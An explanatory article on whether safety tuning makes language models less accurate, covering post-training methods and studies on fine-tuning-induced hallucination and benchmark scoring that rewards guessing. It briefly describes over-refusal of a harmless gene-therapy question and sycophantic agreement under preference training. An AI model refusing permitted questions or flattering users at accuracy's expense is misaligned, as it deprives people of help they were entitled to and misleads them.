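# How Reliable Are Safety-Tuned Language Models for Facts, Citations and Research?

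## Safety tuning and the kinds of factual error

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what came before. Commercial assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions helpfully and refuse requests for help with harmful activities such as fraud or making weapons. Safety tuning is the part of that further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably.

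Researchers, students and journalists now use these assistants to look up facts and find references, and some suspect that safety tuning has made the answers worse. Testing that suspicion requires knowing what each training step does and which kind of bad answer they mean.

### How a company builds an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer gathers an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) until it predicts that text well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models among the training data. Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text. It contains most of what the finished assistant can state about the world, but it is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or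 with more questions, since both patterns occur in its training text.

All training after that point goes by the name of post-training. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers that people have written or chosen. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, write out the standard recipe. For a prompt $x$ and a chosen answer $y_w$, fine-tuning lowers

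$$L_{SFT} = -\log \pi(y_w \mid x),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$. In plain terms, the example answer becomes more likely.

The next step needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that graders preferred. From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second model $r$ that predicts which answers people will prefer. It learns to score the preferred answer $y_w$ above the rejected answer $y_l$ by minimising

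$$L_{reward} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}}.$$

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights to increase

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term penalizes drift from the fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The full version adds a term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. None of these terms measures whether an answer is true. A true answer gets a higher reward than a false one only if the graders tended to notice the difference, which is why sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy, is a persistent concern with this method.

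Newer variants do not use a separate reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preferred and rejected answers themselves. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check instead. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical cases.

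Safety tuning uses these same methods on different data. Most approaches collect sensitive prompts paired with refusals and update the model's weights on them, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Companies also train models towards broader statements of good conduct. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's statement as playing a crucial role in training. So training for helpfulness often can't be clearly separated from training for safety. The public preference data that Li and colleagues used, for instance, mixes the two.

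Many companies place safety classifiers around the finished model. These are separate, usually smaller models that screen requests or answers and can block them. After a block, some products fall back to a less capable model, which answers the flagged request instead. Neither the classifiers nor the fallback changes the main model's weights.

### Six things that can happen to a factual question

Suppose a student asks, "Which type of adeno-associated virus carries the gene in Luxturna? Please give a source." Luxturna is a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness, and adeno-associated viruses are small viruses that gene therapies use to deliver genes into cells. The right answer is type 2, or AAV2.

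- **Correct answer.** The assistant gives AAV2 and cites a report of the clinical trial, which indeed names AAV2.
- **Wrong answer.** It gives AAV9, in the same even tone. AAV9 is a real virus and carries the gene in Zolgensma, a different therapy, so the error looks plausible. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is a hallucination.
- **Abstention.** The reply is "I don't know" in place of an answer.
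- **Refusal.** The assistant declines because it treats a question about engineered viruses as unsafe, whether or not it could have answered. Since the student's question is harmless and merely resembles a harmful one, this is also an over-refusal.
- **Answer by a substitute model.** A classifier flags the question and a weaker model replies. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, most biology and chemistry requests went this way, with a notice to the user.
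- **Correct answer, bad citation.** The assistant gives AAV2, but the paper it cites does not exist (a fabricated reference), or exists and is about Zolgensma. In the second case the citation fails on citation support, which is the question of whether a real source contains what the text attributes to it.

The categories overlap a little, because a substitute model can give a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and a wrong answer can also come with a bad citation. They still call for different remedies. The student can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but would put a wrong answer like AAV9 in the essay without noticing the error.

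Test scores often don't separate wrong answers from declined ones, but Anthropic's own factual tests do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on questions it had to answer from memory, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. Whether Mythos 5.1 is the more accurate model depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a blank. To balance wrong answers against blanks well, a model must also be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

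### Why "safety training made it less accurate" is hard to show

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 biology questions correctly before safety tuning and 62 after. The eight lost answers could have become refusals, abstentions or false answers. Any of these would be a loss to the user, but only false answers would mean that the model misinforms people more often, and refusals could occur even if tuning removed none of the model's knowledge.

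Between the base model and the released version, developers train for tone, format, instruction-following, mathematics, coding and safety, often in the same runs. If the factual score falls during this process, we can only guess whether safety training caused the drop.

Outsiders usually cannot examine the stages of training, because companies tend to release only the final model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an exception, a family of open models released with every training stage, intermediate version and dataset. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, and gives some external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Running the same factual test on versions with and without that training would be more informative than almost any public benchmark table.

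### Three comparisons that can show it

**The same model before and after a training step.** *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for models that reason step by step, puts this as a formula. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before safety training, $\theta$ the weights after it, and $J$ the score on some test of ability. The change is

$$\Delta = J(\theta) - J(\theta_0),$$

and if $\Delta$ is negative, its size is the "safety tax". The same subtraction works for a factual test.

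Li and colleagues trained four small models (three from the Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, and Llama-7B) on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They tested each model before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either RLHF or DPO. To measure factual accuracy, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions, many of which draw on common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by 25% on average, and most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning.

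The drop is a real effect of post-training on those models, but it is weaker evidence about safety tuning. The dataset was general-purpose, so the drop could come from the helpfulness examples, the harmlessness examples, or just from training a small model on 100,000 chatty answers written by another model. The score also counts only correct choices, so it does not distinguish false answers from declined ones. Li and colleagues expected larger models to behave similarly but did not test any, and current commercial models are far larger and are trained much more elaborately.

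The measured effect of safety tuning on factual accuracy also depends on which stages of training are compared. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports safety tests on twelve versions of Olmo 3 from different points in its training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate for the version built for ordinary assistant use was 3.0%. DPO then raised the rate, and the final version's was 3.9%. Nearly all of the safety gain came from supervised fine-tuning, so comparing factual accuracy only before and after the last step would not measure the effect of safety tuning.

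A control model can separate the effect of safety content from the effect of further training. A researcher makes two copies of a model and trains one on, say, 10,000 safety examples and the other on 10,000 harmless examples of similar length and style, with the same settings. If both copies lose the same number of facts, the loss comes from further training in general. If the safety copy loses more, the safety content caused the extra loss.

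The precaution matters because training on one subject can change behaviour on another, so safety training might also affect behaviour unrelated to safety. In the Olmo 3 tests, a version trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics gave unsafe answers to 39.2% of the prompts in a second safety test, AILuminate, compared with 35.4% for the base model.

Huang and colleagues ran an experiment, described by Wang and colleagues, that partly provides such a control. They fine-tuned one reasoning model on two different safety datasets and found that the dataset that improved safety more also reduced general ability more. Because both copies were trained on safety data, the experiment doesn't show what the same amount of neutral training would have done. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a rival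 explanation, that such losses occur because safety examples usually come from another model or from human writers, in a style foreign to the model being trained. If so, a control copy trained on equally foreign text about gardening should also lose general ability.

Some comparisons keep a model's weights fixed and change only the classifiers. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are almost ideal for this because they are one underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that this was still true in November 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the previous version of Fable scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Mythos scored 60.9%. When a safeguard intervened on a cybersecurity task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 did the work instead. Anthropic thinks these interventions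 probably lowered Fable's results.

A filter can therefore lower a product's score by several points without reducing the model's ability. This gap is in coding, so it is not evidence about factual accuracy. It is not evidence about the effects of safety tuning either, because Mythos was also safety-tuned and still refuses most malicious requests.

Comparing two companies' models can't isolate the effect of safety tuning on factual accuracy. If one company's cautious assistant scores lower on facts than a rival's permissive one, the cause could be caution, but it could also be a difference in pretraining text, size, knowledge cutoff, post-training recipe or filters. Even the Olmo 3 versions, which share a developer and a base model, differed enough in data and objectives that the study rules out a causal reading of the gap between them. Causal conclusions are much harder to support across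 companies. Such comparisons are still good for choosing which assistant to use.

### Who thinks what

The belief that making a model safer reduces its ability has some support in earlier research. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* traces the "alignment tax" to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021, and Wang and colleagues cite a later study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF lowered scores on translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Wang and colleagues define the safety tax as something that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" exact, which assumes the conclusion. The formula in *SAVeR$^2$* is better because it allows the tax to be zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, advises measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026),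 the researchers added texts about well-behaved AI during pretraining and saw only a marginal effect on general ability.

Others object that honesty is part of safety, so good safety training should make a model more accurate. Anthropic (2026) does list tests for made-up facts and for honesty under pressure among its key safety evaluations. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) offers some experimental support. The researchers increased the strength of alignment in two open models, using a reward that favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers. TruthfulQA scores rose from 54.3 to 61.1 in a Llama model and from 56.4 to 61.1 in a Qwen model, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found on the same benchmark. But the Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.2 to 65.5.

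A third camp holds that most factual errors have little to do with safety. If a model confuses Luxturna with Zolgensma because of its pretraining text, safety tuning isn't needed to explain the AAV9 answer. Other parts of post-training may also cause errors. Wang and colleagues review several studies, all from before mid-2025, in which models trained to reason at length hallucinated more than models without that training. This camp can also cite what *EvalSafetyGap* calls the shallow alignment hypothesis, that some kinds of post-training change refusals and manner more readily than they change knowledge. The evidence for this hypothesis comes from selected models and settings, and it does not show that such training always leaves the underlying knowledge unchanged.

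## How fine-tuning can teach a model to state facts it does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even when none of the training examples concern safety. The example answers are written by people, or sometimes by stronger models, and can contain facts that the base model never learned. Training the model to imitate these answers teaches it to state details confidently even when it has not learned the relevant facts.

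### Two biographies

A fine-tuning set might include one question about Marie Curie and another about Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a motor car in Great Britain. Both example answers start with the person's year of birth. The base model was trained on thousands of passages about Curie but very few about Driscoll.

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a fifth of the model's answers about either woman include a birth year and the rest are vague. When an answer includes a year, it is right 95% of the time for Curie. For Driscoll, the answers are spread over about a hundred plausible years and are right 1% of the time. The model's chance of producing the year in the example is then 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for Curie and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for Driscoll. The fine-tuning loss, $-\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$, is 1.66 for Curie and 6.21 for Driscoll.

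If fine-tuning makes the model always name a year but teaches it no new facts, the loss falls to 0.05 for Curie and 4.61 for Driscoll. The drop is 1.61 in both cases, so training reinforces the habit just as strongly for Driscoll, whose year the model has not learned, as for Curie. But the model used to give a wrong year for Driscoll in about 20% of its answers, and now it does so in 99%. With enough repetition it could memorise her year, but that would not help it answer questions about other obscure people.

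Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, put this more generally. A model can lower its total loss on a set of unfamiliar examples $D_{unf}$ with a single "blind guess" that ignores the question:

$$P_{unf}(y) = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{unf}} L(P(y), s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the example answer to question $x_i$ and $L$ is the loss. They predicted that the model would fall back on this guess whenever it later met an unfamiliar question. In their illustration, a model that has learned from detailed biographies makes Edith Wilson the wife of Lyndon Johnson (she married Woodrow Wilson). A model that has learned from biographies without the unfamiliar details says only that she was a former first lady.

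### More accurate examples, less accurate model

Surprisingly, fine-tuning a model on truer example answers does not always make it more truthful, as Lin, Gao and colleagues showed in an early study, *FLAME* (NeurIPS 2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to write biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 others for testing. An automatic tool called FActScore split each biography into separate claims and calculated the percentage that were correct.

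The base model scored 39.1% with a few examples in its prompt and 55.4% with a search tool. A copy fine-tuned on the search-assisted biographies scored 35.7%, while a copy fine-tuned on the unaided biographies scored 37.9%, even though the search-assisted biographies had scored higher.

That gap is small, but it became large under DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers. The score fell to 23.5% when the search-assisted biographies were preferred and the unaided ones rejected, with 34.9 false claims and 12.7 true ones per biography. It rose to 41.6% when the unaided model wrote both answers and FActScore picked the better one.

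Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers to ordinary instructions. This cut its biography score from 53.1% to 44.7%. True claims per biography rose from 15.3 to 21.1, but false claims about doubled, from 13.5 to 26.8. They trained a second version on the base model's own answers to instructions that called for facts, and on human answers to the rest. It scored 49.5%, recovering more than half of the loss. The comparison with the base model is not exact, because that model had five sample biographies in its prompt.

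The examples were general instructions, so this loss is evidence about training for helpfulness and says little about safety tuning.

### Testing the explanation

Lin and colleagues thought unfamiliar facts were the likely cause, but their pilot did not check which facts the model already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S base model with ten different prompts, collected 170 answers to each, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

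The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had absorbed few of them. With 50 passes they did a lot. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the fine-tuning set, and $N_{kn}$ and $N_{unk}$ count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. Each unknown fact learned lowers accuracy by roughly as much as a known one raises it.

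In the worst case, where the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes through it. Accuracy fell even on test questions that the base model had always answered correctly, from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Filtering out the unknown facts prevented most of the damage. Relabelling them with "I don't know" also worked, but the model then gave fewer right answers. When half the facts in the training set were unknown, relabelling raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of the questions. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

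Kang and colleagues tested the blind guess more directly, mainly on Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the unfamiliar examples, the correct answers were spread evenly over all four letters for the first copy and split evenly between B and C for the second. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy's choices drifted towards an even spread and the second's towards B and C.

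Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on trivia questions with some answers replaced by "I don't know". They trained one copy with this label on unfamiliar questions and another with it equally often on random ones. Only the first learned to abstain more as questions became less familiar. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance therefore has to find out what that particular model doesn't know, rather than train it on a generic set of modest answers. The researchers saw the same fallback under reinforcement learning, where the reward for abstaining determined whether the model guessed.

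### Why known facts go missing

Blind guessing explains why a model invents answers about people it doesn't know about, but it explains less well why a model forgets what it knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) studies this forgetting in newer models, Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 8B, and reproduces the earlier result. In the smallest model, accuracy on facts it already knew that were not in the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the fine-tuning data contained only facts the model already knew.

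They then taught the model that invented places are in real countries. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds fully. Learning a million city-like names lowered its score on real places it had known by 39 points, whereas learning random identifiers lowered it by only 0 to 4 points at every scale.

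If the damage came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have caused it. If the model had simply run out of room, a million identifiers should have used up as much room as a million names. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with old facts about similar things. In their simplified model of memory, learning answer $a$ for a new subject changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

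$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{new},\, k_{old}\rangle.$$

The vectors $k$ are the model's internal representations of the two subjects, the vectors $u$ stand for answers ($\bar{u}$ is the average over the model's current predictions), and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects' representations are. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, because it represents Bergadena much like a real city. With 10,000 new facts, forgetting rose steadily with this similarity, from 2.1 points for random identifiers to 10.3 for the most city-like names.

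This corrects the simple account, but I don't think it refutes Kang and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known, while Kang and colleagues focused mostly on questions it could not answer. Both effects can occur in the same fine-tuning run.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of facts in the fine-tuning set also matters. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university, and taught a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model about 2,000 of them before fine-tuning. When every fact of one type in the fine-tuning set was new, such as every university, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts greatly reduced accuracy if the set contained no known facts of the same type.

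After such training, the model gave less weight to the person's name in the question and more to the surrounding words. Forcing its attention to stay closer to the original pattern reduced the errors, which suggests that the shift helps cause them. A simpler fix was to train on known facts last. When these facts made up the final 20% of training, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts.

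Kaplan and colleagues instead penalized the model for drifting from the answers of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. They also fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples from a public set called Alpaca. Standard fine-tuning left its factual accuracy 2.6 points below the base model's, while adding the penalty left it 3.1 points above. The 2.6-point loss is probably a better guide to everyday fine-tuning than the larger losses from training sets full of unknown facts.

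### Rewards for length and detail

The next training step can make this problem worse. Graders tend to prefer long, detailed and agreeable answers, and a reward model learns these preferences. A model writing about an obscure person soon runs out of facts it has learned, so the extra detail is likely to be wrong.

Lin and colleagues measured this by training their fine-tuned 70B model further with DPO, using preferences based on how well an answer followed the instruction. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday instructions, a judge model rated the new answers better than the old ones in 72.9% of comparisons, and the answers were 64% longer on average. The biography score fell from 44.7% to 42.3%. Each biography gained 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones on average, so about 70% of the added claims were false.

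Meta's chat version of the 70B model showed the same pattern more strongly. It beat the DPO model in 66.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons but scored only 33.2% on biographies, with an average of 43.6 false claims per biography. Meta trained it for both safety and helpfulness, on data it has not released, so the result can't be attributed to either kind of training.

The factuality-aware training in *FLAME* changes both steps. It starts with the model fine-tuned on its own answers to factual instructions. It then adds a second set of DPO pairs for factual instructions, which favor the answer with the larger share of correct claims. *FLAME* drops a pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. The resulting model scored 47.9% on biographies, compared with 42.3% for the standard recipe. It made fewer false claims per biography (28.5, down from 35.0) and slightly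 more true ones (25.9, up from 24.6). The judge rated the two models' answers about equally.

In one example, the standard model wrote a long and largely wrong biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, while the factuality-aware model gave a short answer. Both wrote detailed and mostly correct accounts of the better-known actor Ji Sung. This is roughly the behaviour one would want, but the factuality-aware model still scored below the base model's 53.1%, so the method reduced the loss from post-training but did not eliminate it.

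The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that Li and colleagues used, detected almost none of this. Every model version that Lin and colleagues trained scored between 29.9% and 31.8% on the test's main measure. A model that only has to choose one short answer cannot add false details to it.

### Rewards for being right

Fine-tuning can reward factual accuracy directly, but the reward model has gaps in its knowledge too. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on answers from a different model, GPT-3.5, scored claims about unfamiliar subjects far too highly. They replaced it with a "conservative" reward model, trained on answers from its own base model. The base model's answers about unfamiliar subjects are mostly wrong, so the reward model learns to give such claims low scores.

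Reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model produced about as many true claims as with the ordinary one, and far fewer false claims. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet series, the fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. After training with the conservative reward model, it said only that the series featured puppets.

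In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) checked claims by web search during training instead of using a model trained to judge truth. Three of them had worked on *FLAME*. The team wanted to address reasoning models' tendency to hallucinate more. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 got 44.7% of its claims right across six tests of long factual answers, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suspect that training focused on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy, but they didn't test that explanation.

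For an answer $y$ with $T$ claims, of which the search supports $F$, their reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{ref}].$$

The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third adds a bonus if a judge model finds the answer better than one from the original model. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ matter a good deal. Without the bonus, a short answer with 9 of 10 claims right beats a long one with 28 of 40 right by 0.82 to 0.68 when $\lambda = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the short answer barely wins, 1.05 to 1.02, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ the long answer wins despite its twelve unsupported claims.

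Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way. Their main version, which used no detail term, raised precision from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.8. The judge preferred the new answers to the original model's slightly more often than not. DPO reached almost the same precision, but the judge preferred its answers to the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons.

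When the reward covered precision and detail but left out the bonus for quality, precision rose to 74.5% and the answers got worse. The model had learned to fill them with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. An answer can therefore get a high factual score and still be useless. These results also depend on automatic checkers, and no humans verified the claims.

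Later work tries to define what a full answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards coverage and truth, and ties the reward to facts the base model already knows, so training doesn't need web searches. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) bases the reward on a separate checklist of information for each question.

### Five training methods compared

If preference training can either add or remove errors, the choice of method might matter too. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student workshop paper at the EACL conference, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. They first fine-tuned it on general instructions, then applied each of the other methods to the fine-tuned model, using preference data that mixed general and safety examples.

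The factuality columns show the share of answers that a larger model judged at least as factual as a reference answer. The last column shows the share of harmful requests in a safety test that the model answered instead of refusing. All figures are for the low-randomness setting.

| Method | How it trains the model | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, harder instructions | Harmful requests answered |
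|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates example answers | 62.0% | 75.8% | 57.9% |
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | Writes answers, which a reward model scores, as in standard RLHF | 58.9% or 65.7% | 74.5% or 84.2% | 18.0% |
| DPO | Learns directly from preferred and rejected answers | 63.4% | 82.7% | 12.6% |
| KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) | Learns from single answers labelled good or bad | 65.8% | 83.9% | 31.2% |
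| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | Imitates preferred answers and avoids rejected ones in one step | 64.2% | 77.1% | 39.0% |

PPO has two factuality scores because the paper's appendix reports two incompatible sets of figures. Janiak and colleagues name DPO and KTO as the most factual methods on new kinds of prompt. Results on the harder instructions support that, but on AlpacaEval the differences are small, and ORPO scores slightly higher than DPO. The judge agreed with human annotators on factuality only 77.6% of the time.

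The ranking may not hold for other models. Supervised fine-tuning did poorly on LLaMA-7B, but on a second model, Qwen2, its factuality score held up better on new prompts than those of DPO, KTO or ORPO.

Comparing the last column with the other two shows that DPO, KTO and ORPO all made the model answer far fewer harmful requests without lowering its factuality score. This is evidence against the idea that safety training automatically makes a model much less factual. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety examples, because no copy of the model went through the same preference training without them.

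### Small models and current assistants

Most of these experiments used small open models. Kang, Kaplan, Chen, Janiak and their colleagues trained only models with up to about 8 billion weights. Dang and colleagues worked mainly with 1.5 billion weights but confirmed their key findings on models with up to 32 billion. The main *FLAME* results come from a 70-billion-weight open model from 2023, and Gekhman and colleagues' main results come from one Google model from the same year.

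The effect may well be weaker in current commercial assistants. A larger model has learned more facts, so fewer of the example answers will be new to it. Developers have also known about the problem for some time, and Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta already took care to match Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. But no model has learned every obscure biography, and none of these researchers fine-tuned a current commercial model to see how much of the effect remains.

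## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess, but removing those examples would leave other causes in place. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that pretraining makes a base model state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none, and that developers then judge their models with tests on which guessing can only raise the score. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which adds an experiment on four commercial models.

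### False statements from error-free text

The proof starts from the idea that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. A high probability counts as the verdict "valid" and a low one as "error". With the cut-off at $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible falsehoods, Kalai and colleagues prove that

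$$err \geq 2 \cdot err_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $err$ is the share of falsehoods in what the model generates, $err_{iiv}$ is the share of the test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model and the training text each give to statements above the cut-off. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because if the two totals differed much, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would lower its loss.

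The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. Each falsehood makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but a model that misclassifies it as true gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and so generates it at more than twice that rate. True statements below the cut-off also lead to errors. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does, and if only a few true statements are there, most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

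If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, a model has no information about which date is right and which 364 are wrong. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. Half the test items are true, and it gets all of those wrong, so $err_{iiv}$ is one half. The bound is then $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which matches the error rate of a model that picks a date at random. The model could avoid the error by always answering "I don't know", but then it would be a poor model of text in which people do state birthdays, and $\delta$ would be large.

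For arbitrary facts like these, the researchers also estimate how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how often the next item will be completely new. In full, with $N$ training examples and a share $sr$ of facts seen once, the theorem gives, with 99% probability,

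$$err \geq sr - \frac{2}{\min|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The correction for sample size is large unless the dataset is very large. With $\delta = 0$, it reduces the 20% to about 8% for a million examples, but only to 19% for a billion.

The theory fits country capitals, which appear very often in training text and which models rarely get wrong. It fits book and article references less well. People mention publications repeatedly, so few should appear only once in training text, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

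All of this concerns base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, argues that hallucinations are avoidable, contrary to a common claim, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A program that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The more practical question is therefore why post-training doesn't teach models to withhold more of their bad guesses.

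### What a wrong answer costs

On a test that counts only right answers, a mistake and a blank both score zero, so even a 1% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" could still score lower under its instructions than a fair answer with factual errors.

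Results from two OpenAI models show how misleading such scores can be. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show their scores after adding a penalty for each wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score with no penalty (accuracy) | 16.0 | 20.6 |
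| Score with 1 point off per error | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score with 3 points off per error | −46.4 | −209.8 |

OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Its higher score doesn't seem to come from greater knowledge, because when the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

The remedy is an error penalty, which several national exams use or have used. A developer picks a threshold $t$ and scores a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

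$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% sure of AAV2 would score $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it would average $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so it should answer. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the model that is 60% sure averages 0.6 by answering and 0 by abstaining, and even a model that is 5% sure should answer. The net score that Anthropic reports, right answers minus wrong ones, is the same rule with $t = 0.5$.

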